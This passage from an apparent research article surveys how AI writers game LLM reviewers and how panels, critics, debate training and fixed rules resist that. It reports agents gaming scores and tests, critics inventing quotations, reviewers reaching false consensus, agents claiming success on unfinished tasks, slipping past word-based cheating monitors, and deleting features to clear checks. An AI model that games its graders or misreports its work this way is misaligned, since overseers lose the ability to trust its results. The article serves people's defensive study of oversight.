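The test produced 14 attempts at gaming and 35 honest failures. One small auditor, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 13 of the attempts but also flagged 20 honest failures. With different instructions, it flagged no honest failures but caught only four attempts. A more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught nine attempts and flagged one honest failure. The sample is small, and honest failures are usually far more common than gaming. With 1,000 honest failures instead of 35, the same error rates would give about 570 false alarms from Llama with its first instructions and about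 29 from Gemini.

Kezendirane then tried an exploit that the instructions didn't name, in which the agent added orders to the list and completed them to raise its percentage. Gemini usually described this action correctly but never flagged it, even when its instructions defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress. In a second test with 25 new examples, it again flagged none. The small auditor flagged all 25 and none of the 25 similar but honest logs, but its explanations described actions that the agent had never taken. Someone who judged the flags by those explanations might have dismissed them all.

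## Does a second or adversarial reviewer stop the gaming?

When a writer has learned to fool one reviewer, the natural response is to add another. There are at least four ways to do this, and each guards against a different kind of error.

| Design | What happens | Error it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Voting panel | Several reviewers judge the same draft separately, and software combines their votes | A mistake that only one reviewer makes |
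| Reviewer from another family | A model from a different developer reviews the draft | A mistake that the writer's own model would also make as a reviewer |
| Adversarial reviewer | A model looks for faults in the draft or in the first reviewer's verdict | A fault that the first reviewer missed or excused |
| Debate | A critic argues against the draft, the writer may reply, and a reviewer decides after reading both | A fault that the reviewer can't find alone but can recognise once someone points it out |

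A team can combine these designs or run any of them in a fresh context, where the reviewer sees the draft without the conversation that produced it. All four require extra model calls and add another LLM with its own weaknesses.

### What a panel's agreement is worth

Suppose the magazine uses three reviewers, each of which accepts 10% of bad drafts, and publishes an article only if all three accept it. If their errors are independent, 0.1% of bad drafts get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they always make the same mistakes, 10% get through, because the second and third reviewers catch nothing the first one missed.

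Requiring unanimity also rejects more good drafts. If each reviewer independently passes 90% of good drafts, all three will pass only 73% of them. A majority vote would pass 97% of the good drafts and 2.8% of the bad ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent real reviewers are. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as ground truth. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

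independent votes = reviewers / (1 + (reviewers − 1) × average correlation)

For this panel, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more reviewers of the same sort could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the sentence pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was wrong 9% of the time even when it was unanimous. Its majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous even to people, but the number of independent votes was only slightly higher (2.5) on a test where the panel was right 89% of the time.

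A panel can still be a reasonable choice for a team that doesn't know which of its reviewers is best, since finding out requires ground truth. But evidence from other fields isn't encouraging either. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites a test of a decision-support system for children's medicine in which panels agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single model.

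Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, studied the most dangerous case, where every reviewer accepts the same false claim. They took true claims, falsified some by changing a number or a name, and showed them to three small models without a source to consult. When a number had changed, all three models accepted the same false claim about 3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. When a name had changed, they did so 18 times as often. When the models also received a trusted reference text, they never all accepted the same false claim.

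A gate that sends only disagreements to a person will miss these cases, because the reviewers agree. Zhou and Lin instead first test the panel on claims known to be false. If the reviewers make the same errors too often, the software checks every claim the panel accepts against a reference. With references from an ordinary search tool, this check still reduced false acceptances, but the panel also accepted fewer true claims. The magazine should probably make sure its reviewer has the source documents before paying for two more reviewers.

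### A panel against a trained writer

The models in those tests judged claims and sentences that nobody had optimised to fool them, but Zhou's three-model panel reviewed answers from a writer that had learned to make its wrong answers convincing. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each reviewer and the whole panel accepted in one run. The fourth row is the product of the three individual rates.

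| Reviewer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (also the writer) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three, if errors were independent | 24% | 47% |
| All three, as measured | 44% | 55% |

Shared errors account for only about 8 percentage points of the 55%. After training, the individual reviewers were so easy to fool that a fully independent panel would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers. Shared errors mattered more before training, when they nearly doubled the rate. The 55% also comes from the mildest of three runs, which averaged 65% after training.

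Changing the voting rule would not have helped much. Zhou shows mathematically that if every reviewer is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, a writer whose wrong answers become more plausible will do at least as well as before. This holds under unanimity, a majority vote or any other rule in which an extra vote to accept never counts against the answer.

Training against the whole panel made the gaming worse. When Zhou used the panel's unanimous approval as the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while true accuracy stayed the same. The writer had apparently learned to satisfy reviewers in general, since a larger model that took no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%. After training against a single reviewer, the same outside model had accepted 77%.

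These reviewers were small, and they accepted about half or more of the wrong answers before training began. A panel of stronger reviewers should accept far fewer at the start, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that the rate would stay low during training.

### A reviewer from another family

One reason to use a different developer's model as the reviewer is self-preference, the tendency of models to favour their own work. A model that rates its own answers highly may simply write good answers, so high ratings alone don't prove self-preference. *Verification Mirage* (2026) avoided this problem by considering only wrong answers to questions about medical images. It hid which model had written each answer and adjusted for how lenient each reviewer was and how convincing each writer's errors were. Every reviewer was still more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models.

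Removing the writer's name from a draft does little to stop a model from favouring its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical study, each model ranked its own answer more favourably than outside models ranked it. Hiding the models' identities removed only about 8% of the bias.

One likely cause is that a reviewer can't spot a mistake it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLM reviewers overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared models that checked their own solutions with models that checked solutions from another model family, and Zhou cites it as evidence that checking another family's solutions is more reliable.

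A reviewer from a different model family may still make the same mistakes. *OSReward* (2026) tested reviewers of agents that operate a computer. Every reviewer's most common error was accepting an unfinished task, which made up at least 48% of its mistakes. The reviewers relied much more on the agent's own account of its work than on the screenshots. An agent that learned to claim success after every failed task could therefore fool all of them.

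Two experiments measured what a second model adds, both using ordinary errors rather than gaming. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, did no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

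*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separately counted the failing programs that review repaired and the working programs it broke. One model wrote a program for each of 116 competition problems, and another read the draft and returned a final version without running any code. Hidden tests determined which programs worked before and after review.

| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Repaired | Broken | Passed after review |
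|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | Codex GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Codex GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |

When Claude reviewed Codex's drafts, 21 more programs worked, but Codex gained 15 by reviewing its own drafts, so most of the benefit didn't require a reviewer from a different model family. When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, it broke 13 working programs and repaired only three. No pairing beat Claude working alone, which also cost about half as much as having Claude review Codex.

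The harm came partly from requiring the reviewer to submit a complete program every time. Xiang and colleagues describe one case in which Codex replaced a working method with one that failed. A reviewer that could only accept or reject the program couldn't have broken it directly, though it could have sent it back for a needless revision. Xiang and colleagues suggest making the reviewer first decide whether to intervene.

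### What a fresh context adds

A reviewer that has seen the writer's instructions, plans and earlier drafts may repeat the reasoning that led to an error. Starting a new session removes that material and takes one more call. This precaution is popular, but its measured benefit is modest.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the same 30 texts and programs under several conditions. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that matched a planted one. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, a statistically significant drop from the fresh session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly different from the fresh session.

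The experiment supports starting a new session over asking the same question twice, but it doesn't establish that a fresh reviewer beats a single review in the original session. Song reported that it did in the first version of the paper, but later excluded one of the three original-session runs because he couldn't verify its records. Without that run, the difference wasn't significant. The fresh reviewer also didn't see the original request, so the comparison changed two things at once. Even in the fresh session, a review found only 27% of the planted errors.

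A fresh context is more likely to help when the history contains pressure to approve. In the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, a copy of the reviewer that hadn't seen the earlier revisions stayed closer to human scores. In Cahyono's game, erasing the models' memory ended their blind acceptance. A new session can also give the same model a narrower job. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a checker with the same weights can still catch an error if it focuses on one claim and looks up the source. But a fresh context won't remove a blind spot in the weights. The trained writer in Zhou's experiment fooled the reviewers even though they saw only a question and an answer.

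### A critic that checks the reviewer

A first reviewer may approve everything or raise objections that don't matter. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) added a critic to check the reviewer's work. The writer produces a program, the reviewer comments on it, and the critic looks for false objections and missed faults in the review. The reviewer and critic can exchange up to five rounds of text, during which nobody may change the program. Once they agree, the writer revises the program and the process repeats until neither finds any faults on the first pass.

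On 105 programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 77% without any review. Adding one reviewer did not change the pass rate, and two separate reviewers gave 75%. A larger system, with three reviewers and a fourth model to combine their reports, reached 82%. A reviewer paired with a critic reached 87%. All the roles used the same model, so the gain did not come from mixing model families. However, the writer could revise several times with the critic but only once with the single reviewer, so the roles were not the only difference.

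The same method came last of four when Qiu and Gill measured how well each method's comments on 100 real code changes matched those of human reviewers. The critic often agreed with weak objections and added speculative ones. In one case, the critic found a real bug but gave in when the reviewer dismissed the finding without citing any code. The two models then reported agreement and left the bug out of their review. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. Anyone who saw only the final verdict would have taken their agreement for independent confirmation.

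Qiu and Gill fixed the problem by changing the instructions. A critic that disagreed now had to either cite code that contradicted the reviewer or say that it had only a concern. The reviewer had to answer a concern by citing code that confirmed or refuted the bug. F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest of the four methods. They measured this on the same 100 code changes that had exposed the problem, so some of the gain may not carry over to new ones. The scores also depend on an LLM's judgment of which comments matched.

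On 500 real software issues, adding the reviewer and critic raised the share solved from 71.6% to 75.2%, or by 18 issues, and used about 4.5 times as many tokens. They also did some harm. In one task, the reviewer raised a question about a case that the issue hadn't mentioned, the critic didn't reject it, and the writer added code that made a simple fix fail. Having a second model check the reviewer's objections therefore doesn't eliminate the risk of invented ones. The writer also wasn't trained against the reviewer and critic, so the results cover ordinary mistakes and don't show how well the pair would work against a writer that had learned to get approval from both.

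### Training a writer against an opponent

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's test of an adversarial critic in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The writer, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved a competition-style mathematics problem. The same model, with different instructions, then acted as critic and wrote a short case against the solution. The reviewer, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The writer and critic were each rewarded according to their share of the votes, so if six went to the writer, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training improved the model in both roles, while the reviewer stayed fixed. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

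Without a critic, the writer's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. The writer had learned to insert comments made to look like the reviewer's own. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the reviewer's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

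With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

of the gap. That is only about two percentage points. The stability matters more, because a team without ground truth can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop.

The critic also learned to game the reviewer. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, so the researchers capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. They told the critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it only when the reviewer voted against the writer, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When the researchers weakened the reviewer, the critic made up quotations from the solution and put its claims in capital letters. Letting the writer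 reply helped the weakened reviewer judge more accurately, although the writer also started using bold type and making accusations.

In their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible whatever the truth. They accept that the critic may lie, because they keep only the writer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. This reasoning is sensible for training, but it doesn't apply to a gate that decides on one article at a time, where a persuasive false objection can stop a good article or send it back for unnecessary changes.

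Adding a critic to an existing gate is different from training a writer through debate. In preliminary runs, critics that did not train alongside the writer did no better than no critic at all. Kenton and colleagues also cite an experiment in which debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the reviewer at judging what was correct.

The main results come from mathematics problems with definite answers, where the reviewer could often check the work by redoing it. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasion to be harder to separate from sound argument on subjective tasks, which they leave for future work. Most of the magazine's articles involve subjective tasks.

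### Objections that software can test

A critic that must prove its objections has less opportunity to make unfounded ones. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a reviewer of competition programs called Arbiter. Arbiter reads a problem and a program, runs its own tests and gives a verdict. If it rejects the program for anything other than a failure to compile, it must supply code that generates an input on which the program should fail. Separate software checks that the input is legal, runs the program on it and compares the result with a reference solution. Arbiter never sees that solution or the official tests.

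The training reward depended mainly on this evidence. A correct rejection earned only 0.05 points. Code that ran earned another 0.05, a legal input 0.10, an input that broke the program 0.75, and naming the right type of failure 0.05. In a trial that rewarded only the verdict, the reviewer's average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to less than one. It nearly stopped testing because 85% of the training programs were faulty, so rejecting a program without testing it was usually correct.

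After full training, Arbiter found a working counterexample for 63% of faulty programs, up from 41%. On a test set that also included correct programs, its verdict accuracy rose from 71% to 87%. However, a working counterexample doesn't guarantee that the explanation is right. Three competitive programmers checked 400 explanations, and in 10% of the cases where the explanation was wrong or empty, the counterexample had still worked.

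Acceptance remains the weak point. One failing input proves that a program is faulty, but a failure to find one doesn't prove that it is correct, so Arbiter can accept a program without evidence. Deng and colleagues tried deducting half a point during training for each faulty program it accepted. The harder part of their test set had 210 correct programs and 420 faulty ones, and the published percentages imply these counts:

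| Training | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No extra penalty | 161 | 46 |
| Half-point penalty | 132 | 31 |

The penalty kept out 15 more faulty programs but also kept out 29 good ones, and the researchers left it out of the final version. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a model that learned factual answers from an LLM reviewer's verdicts. With a stricter reviewer, the model learned fewer wrong answers but also withheld more right ones.

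The magazine has no reference solution to run, but it could require an objection to quote both the disputed sentence and the passage in the source document that contradicts it. Code could confirm that both quotations exist, which would stop a critic from inventing a passage. Code couldn't check whether the passage contradicts the sentence, and the requirement wouldn't catch a hollow citation that no reviewer had questioned.

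## What do fixed rules and anti-gaming checks stop, and what do they miss?

Flattery that sways an LLM reviewer has no effect on ordinary code. *Local-First RSI* (2026) describes a small test using software that rewrites an agent's instructions and keeps the versions that pass a gate. Some versions were decoys that improved nothing but flattered the grader, echoed its vocabulary or imitated a format it might like. A 32-billion-parameter LLM reviewer kept the decoys in 8 of 11 trials and missed the one real improvement in all three runs. Code that compared the agent's output with fixed test data kept none of the decoys.

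A writer can still game code by supplying whatever the code counts. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B with a reward based only on the number of citations, the density of legal jargon and the length of the response. On 320 yes-or-no legal questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with a usable answer dropped from 90% to 11%. The figures imply that when the model did answer, it was right about 66% of the time, up from 56%, so the training had taught it to avoid answering.

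An anti-gaming gate is a set of fixed rules around a reviewer, each meant to block a known shortcut. The table lists the common kinds.

| Rule | Shortcut it closes | How a writer can meet it without better work |
|---|---|---|
| Each claim needs a quotation that code can find in the source | Inventing evidence | Quote a real passage that doesn't support the claim |
| The file must open, and the text must stay within a set length | Submitting broken files or padding | Put poor content in a valid file, or pad up to the limit |
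| Certain phrases are banned | Known flattery, stock terms or instructions to cheat | Use other words |
| Each revision may change only so much | Replacing the instructions wholesale, or memorising test cases | Make one small harmful edit, or spread a large one over several rounds |
| Code can reject work that the reviewer approved | Persuading the reviewer to excuse a fault that code can detect | Satisfy the code, then persuade the reviewer about everything else |

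### Format as a condition

A format rule works best as a condition for earning any reward. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), researchers trained agents to produce spreadsheets, Word documents and reports. An agent could write plain text, give the file a name ending in .docx and still collect partial credit, because the LLM that applied the rubric judged only the text. Agents exploited this more and more as training went on. The researchers added a fixed rule that runs before the rubric:

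reward = (1 if the file is valid, 0 if not) × rubric score

With a small Gemma model, the reward rose steadily under a rule that the output must be a valid Word document, but collapsed after step 40 without the rule. Catching a bad report in a valid file still depends on the reviewer.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) explains why the software should multiply the scores for separate criteria instead of adding them. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a tidy layout earns another. If the software adds the scores, a tidy wrong answer gets half marks, so a writer that can't solve the problem will produce tidy wrong answers. Multiplying gives those answers nothing, because their score for correctness is zero.

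Rules that only deduct points have a similar advantage, because an agent can't build up a score just by obeying them. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses an LLM to judge, among other things, whether a coding agent has repeatedly tried to fix a fault and test it again. An agent could satisfy this by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. The paper therefore adds fixed rules that deduct a point for patterns such as consecutive repetition and commands that do nothing. It reports that these rules largely prevent the most common tricks. An agent that altered each command slightly might still get past a rule against exact repetition.

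It's often hard to tell how much a single rule contributed. In *Maco-RL* (2026), training collapsed repeatedly, partly because an LLM grader was lenient with invalid tool calls. The researchers tightened the checks on execution, shortened the runs and gave malformed calls no reward. Training then stayed stable for 100 steps, but they had made all three changes together.

### When the writer changes its wording

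A ban on certain words is the easiest rule for a writer to get around. *hacktrace* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on programming problems, with a reward for passing the visible tests and a penalty for solutions that looked like cheating. One version of the penalty, which judged solutions by their words, at first separated cheating from honest work well, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. By step 240 the score had fallen to 0.14, so the penalty usually rated honest solutions as more suspicious than cheating ones.

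The cheating solutions had mostly lost their comments, and 339 of 344 now fell below the suspicion threshold. Cheating returned to 46% of the passing solutions. A monitor that read the model's internal states and was not used in training still flagged 96% of the cheats that got past the word-based penalty.

Fixed rules can work better if they cover more than wording. A penalty that combined a wider set of features kept cheating at 1.2% over the same 240 steps. However, 240 steps is a short test, and the main reward did not come from an LLM reviewer.

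### How PROCTOR divides the work

Wahi designed PROCTOR in response to the contract and code-review failures described earlier. It uses four roles to improve a writer's instructions, and no role can both propose a change and apply it.

| Role | What it does | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Diagnoses why test cases failed | Suggest new wording |
| Optimiser | Drafts an edit to the instructions | Run tests or apply the edit |
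| Teacher | Accepts or rejects the draft after reading it | Write or apply anything |
| Orchestrator | Runs tests, applies edits and restores old versions | Apply an edit that the checks or the Teacher rejected |

The Teacher is an LLM reviewer that judges edits. The Critic, optimiser and Teacher have no tools and no memory of earlier rounds. Their only input is what the Orchestrator sends them.

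PROCTOR first isolates the writer by clearing old results from the workspace and removing the file tools, so that the writer can't look up the answers. Systems other than Wahi's need this too. On one set of coding tasks in an early *Maco-RL* run, models recovered reference solutions from places such as leftover build files in 12% of all attempts and 43% of the attempts that earned a reward.

Isolation also caused the four timeouts mentioned earlier, because the writer kept trying to open a reference file. Adding a polite line that told it to skip missing tools fixed two of those cases. The other two recovered only after the optimiser moved the new line above the old instruction and stated that the new line took priority.

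Each round then follows the same order:

1. The Critic reads the failed training cases and diagnoses the cause.
2. The optimiser drafts an edit from the diagnosis.
3. Code rejects the edit if it adds more than one example, changes more than two instructions, tells the writer to read files or run commands, or breaks the required output format. The limit on changes rises to five if the Critic has called for a larger restructuring.
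4. The Teacher judges whether the edit is general, well structured, concise and possible to follow.
5. The Orchestrator applies the edit and reruns the training cases.

If an edit fails at step 3, 4 or 5, the optimiser can revise it up to three times. If it still fails, the Orchestrator abandons the round and restores the last good instructions.

Wahi also writes the rule in symbols. Let S be the current instructions, p the proposed edit, and S ⊕ p the instructions after the edit. M(p) is 1 if the edit passes every mechanical check, T(p) is 1 if the Teacher accepts it, and R is the pass rate on the training cases.

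apply p only if M(p) ∧ T(p) = 1

keep p only if R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S)

The Orchestrator applies an edit only if both the code and the Teacher accept it, and keeps it only if the pass rate doesn't fall. When M(p) is 0, the first condition fails even if the Teacher accepts the edit. The second condition also lets through edits that make no measurable difference. Since each pass rate comes from a single run and can vary by one case, a slightly harmful edit may also be kept.

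This order also uses the least compute. On one run with 100 cases, the Critic, optimiser and Teacher used about 15,000 tokens in total, while running the test cases used about 45 million, so it makes sense to reject a broken edit before running them on it. *VReAct* (2026), a design for checking an agent's plans and answers, follows the same principle and uses an LLM reviewer only where the fixed checks are inconclusive.

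### Thirteen interventions in about fifty rounds

Wahi's automatic checks intervened 13 times across ten test suites.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the writer to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| The writer passed a canary case | 1 |

The six edits in the first row all passed the mechanical checks, and the Teacher approved them, but testing then showed that they made the writer worse. One cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Those percentages fit Wahi's smallest suite, where they would mean a drop from eight passes out of nine to three. The Teacher can read an edit but can't tell from the text how the writer will behave, so even careful reading couldn't have replaced re-testing.

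Wahi counts each of the 13 as a bad change averted, but only ten are clear cases. The two edits with too many examples may not have been bad. The optimiser's guidance permits three examples and four changed instructions, while the code permits only one example and two changed instructions, so an optimiser could follow its guidance and still break the rule. The paper elsewhere credits a human audit with catching the placeholder. It also doesn't compare the system with one that lacked the checks, or estimate how many bad edits the checks missed and how many good ones they rejected.

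No check fired on the 100-case run. Wahi describes the checks as insurance against rare but damaging events, which fits the 13 interventions in about fifty rounds.

Wahi calls re-testing the ground truth for keeping an edit, but an LLM decides whether the writer's output passes in the two free-form contract suites and whether explanations pass in the compliance suites. The preamble of favoured keywords would therefore pass the re-test easily. It could also pass the mechanical checks, since it needs only a small edit and no forbidden command, which would leave only the Teacher to stop it. The edit that deleted the tax rules could get through in the same way, because the wrong label made the score rise.

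Wahi acknowledges three kinds of failure that PROCTOR has no mechanical way to address. In one, the reviewer treats a trivial fault as worse than a serious one. In another, the reviewer rejects a sound explanation because it differs from the reference.

In PROCTOR, the Teacher also scans each edit for stretches of roughly ten or more words copied from a test case, to catch an optimiser that is memorising answers. Code could do this with an ordinary string comparison, which would take less compute and give the same result every time.

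### How retries reveal the gate

PROCTOR's defences contain a retry loop. The optimiser starts each round afresh, but within a round it retains the objections to its earlier drafts. This makes revision more efficient, but it also gives the optimiser information about what this Teacher accepts. Wahi concedes that an edit accepted on the third attempt may be a real improvement or may only be more likely to pass this Teacher.

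Fixed rules can also reveal how to evade them. Wahi doesn't publish the list of phrases that PROCTOR searches for, because it would also show how to get around the check. But the software gives the optimiser the exact reason for every mechanical rejection. This is harmless when the rule is exactly what the team wants, such as "the output must parse", because the optimiser can pass only by producing output that parses. When the rule is a list of suspicious phrases, however, a rejection can show the optimiser which wording to avoid.

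A cap on retries limits how many times a model can learn from the reviewer's feedback. Its value also depends on what happens when the attempts run out. PROCTOR restores the last good version, so repeated failures change nothing. If a gate instead approves whatever remains after the last attempt, a model can get bad work through by failing until it reaches the cap. The magazine could probably set a low cap, because in the essay experiment with GPT-3.5, human readers saw little or no improvement after the first round of revision.

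### Fixes that bring new exploits

Blocking one exploit can lead a writer to another. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict what a person would say next in a conversation. An LLM reviewer compared each prediction with the person's real reply and scored how close it was in meaning and how much of the real reply's information it contained. The model learned to write very long replies, repeat recent lines word for word and offer several possible replies in brackets.

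The researchers filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the length reward led to other exploits. The reviewer's scores rose throughout training, but when two people compared 100 of the trained model's replies with the real ones, the model's replies never won. Before training, they had won 36.5% of such comparisons.

The researchers got a much better result when they dropped the reviewer and instead rewarded the model for making the person's actual reply more probable. The model's replies then won 49.75% of comparisons with real ones, or about half. This method requires a real reply for every training example. The magazine could use old articles in a similar way, but that would train the writer to imitate them.

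Adding fixed checks to an LLM judge made grading more accurate in *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents use simulated phone apps. Code checks details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to, and an LLM judges free text, such as the wording of the reply. On 450 runs that people had labelled, this combination agreed with the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for an LLM judging alone. Nearly half of the runs that the lone LLM accepted were failures, compared with about 1% of those the combination accepted.

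When the researchers used the combined checker as a training reward, the agent learned to exploit it in search tasks, where the only action that counts is the final message to the user and most of the decision rests on the LLM. The agent filled this message with increasingly complex text that looked like code but contained no useful information. The text overwhelmed the LLM, which accepted it. The researchers then added a general check on the message's style, and they report that it stopped this exploit and prevented further reward hacking in later runs.

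An LLM performs the style check, so an effective fix doesn't have to be a fixed rule. This fix may have held when the length reward didn't because the exploit was easier to spot. A message full of code looks nothing like a normal answer to "Which city do most of my friends live in?", while a padded reply differs from a good one only in degree.

### Was the fault repaired or just removed?

A writer can satisfy an objection by deleting whatever the reviewer objected to. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured how often coding agents do this. It planted violations of project rules in 25 code changes, each adding a small feature to an open-source project. Three Claude models tried to fix the changes, first alone and then with reports from a commercial checker that described and located each violation. With a further rule, the checker also alerted the agent when it had removed a file that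 the change was meant to add. The table shows how many of 125 runs cleared the violations by removing the new feature.

| Model | No checker | Checker without the deletion rule | Checker with the deletion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

A gate that checked only whether the violation was gone would have counted all of these as successes. Without the deletion rule, it would have passed 86 to 100% of the runs that used the checker, but the agents had repaired the code and kept the feature in only 71 to 86%. With the rule, agents mostly rewrote the code instead of deleting it, and each change cost 13 to 42% more. Wynter's company makes the checker and Wynter's team wrote the scoring program, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

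The rule covered whole files, so it missed some deletions inside them. Wynter later inspected 851 apparent repairs from all parts of the study. In 21 of them, the agent had kept the file but deleted the behaviour the change was supposed to add. Another 50 did not compile, because the agents had no compiler to test their work.

A reviewer's list of objections can also narrow what the writer looks for. One change broke four calls to the same function, but the checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed that call and left the other three broken. Without the checker, it fixed all four in every run.

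Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, argues that software should call an objection resolved only on evidence tied to a particular version of the code. Suppose a reviewer notices that a program accepts −3 as a quantity, although quantities must be positive. Reformatting the line makes the comment look addressed. A new rule against negative numbers handles the reviewer's example but still lets zero through. Even a complete fix may fail months later, when somebody edits other code that the fix relies on.

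Alenezi simulated such histories for 441 objections to small Python programs. A rule that marked an objection as resolved once the lines the reviewer had commented on changed was wrong in 73% of the cases where the fault was still present. Running the reviewer's own example on every version cut the error rate to 37%, and running three different tests cut it to 11%. Checks that stopped after the first success missed every fault that came back, while repeating the three tests whenever relevant code changed caught about 80% of them.

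The histories were artificial, and Alenezi built the partial fixes to pass the reviewer's example. The percentages therefore don't show how often this happens in real projects or in products such as Copilot, whose method for closing comments isn't public. They do support testing a fix on more than the one example in the objection.

The magazine's reviewer flagged three figures that had no sources. The writer could resolve the objection by deleting all three. That is the honest choice if the figures aren't in the documents, but it weakens the article if they are and a reader needs them. Code can list the figures removed between drafts, and the reviewer or an editor can then decide whether the article still needed them.

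### Judgements that no rule can make

Some requirements that seem to need judgement can become mechanical tests. *Bounded Loops* (2026) checks for a number, a unit and a deadline in date format instead of judging whether an objective is measurable. "Raise reader happiness by 40 units by 2027-03-01" would presumably pass. The rule catches an honest writer who forgot the deadline, but a writer under pressure can learn to include all three items without making the objective measurable.

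Originality and usefulness are even harder to check with code. Code can measure how much an article overlaps with earlier ones, but a page of random words would also have almost no overlap. Usefulness depends on what readers already know and what they need the article for, and the article's text doesn't contain that information.

Wahi describes a case where the text of a rule can't show, even in principle, whether it will generalise. An optimiser might add a limit on contract length because a professional standard sets that limit, or because three failed test cases happened to exceed it. A limit based on the standard will hold for new contracts and one based on the test cases may not, yet the wording can be identical. PROCTOR leaves this judgement to the Teacher, which can make an informed guess but has only the edit and the failed cases to go on.

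Wahi responds to these limits by arguing that the rules only need to restrict what the LLM's verdict can do, not judge quality. If a draft must satisfy both the rules and the reviewer, adding the rules can't increase the share of bad drafts that gets through. Suppose the magazine's reviewer passes 10% of bad drafts and its rules catch 60% of them. If their errors are independent, 4% will pass both. In the worst case, where the rules catch only drafts that the reviewer would have rejected anyway, 10% will still pass. The drawback is that any rule will sometimes reject a good draft.

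This is a sound argument for adding rules, but the calculation assumes that the writer's drafts stay the same. If training moves the writer towards faults that the rules don't cover, the gate stops only what the reviewer catches, and the reviewer may catch less in those drafts than it did in testing. In the runs with one banned pattern, described earlier, the writer quickly switched to another.

The protection also depends on what the software does when a rule crashes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) checked an agent's actions against four fixed rules before they ran, and most of the improvement in completed tasks came from the rule that checked whether a cancellation was allowed. If a rule crashed, the software let the action go ahead, to avoid blocking good work by mistake. That is reasonable for ordinary errors, but when an agent is optimised against the rules, any input that crashes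 a rule gets past it.

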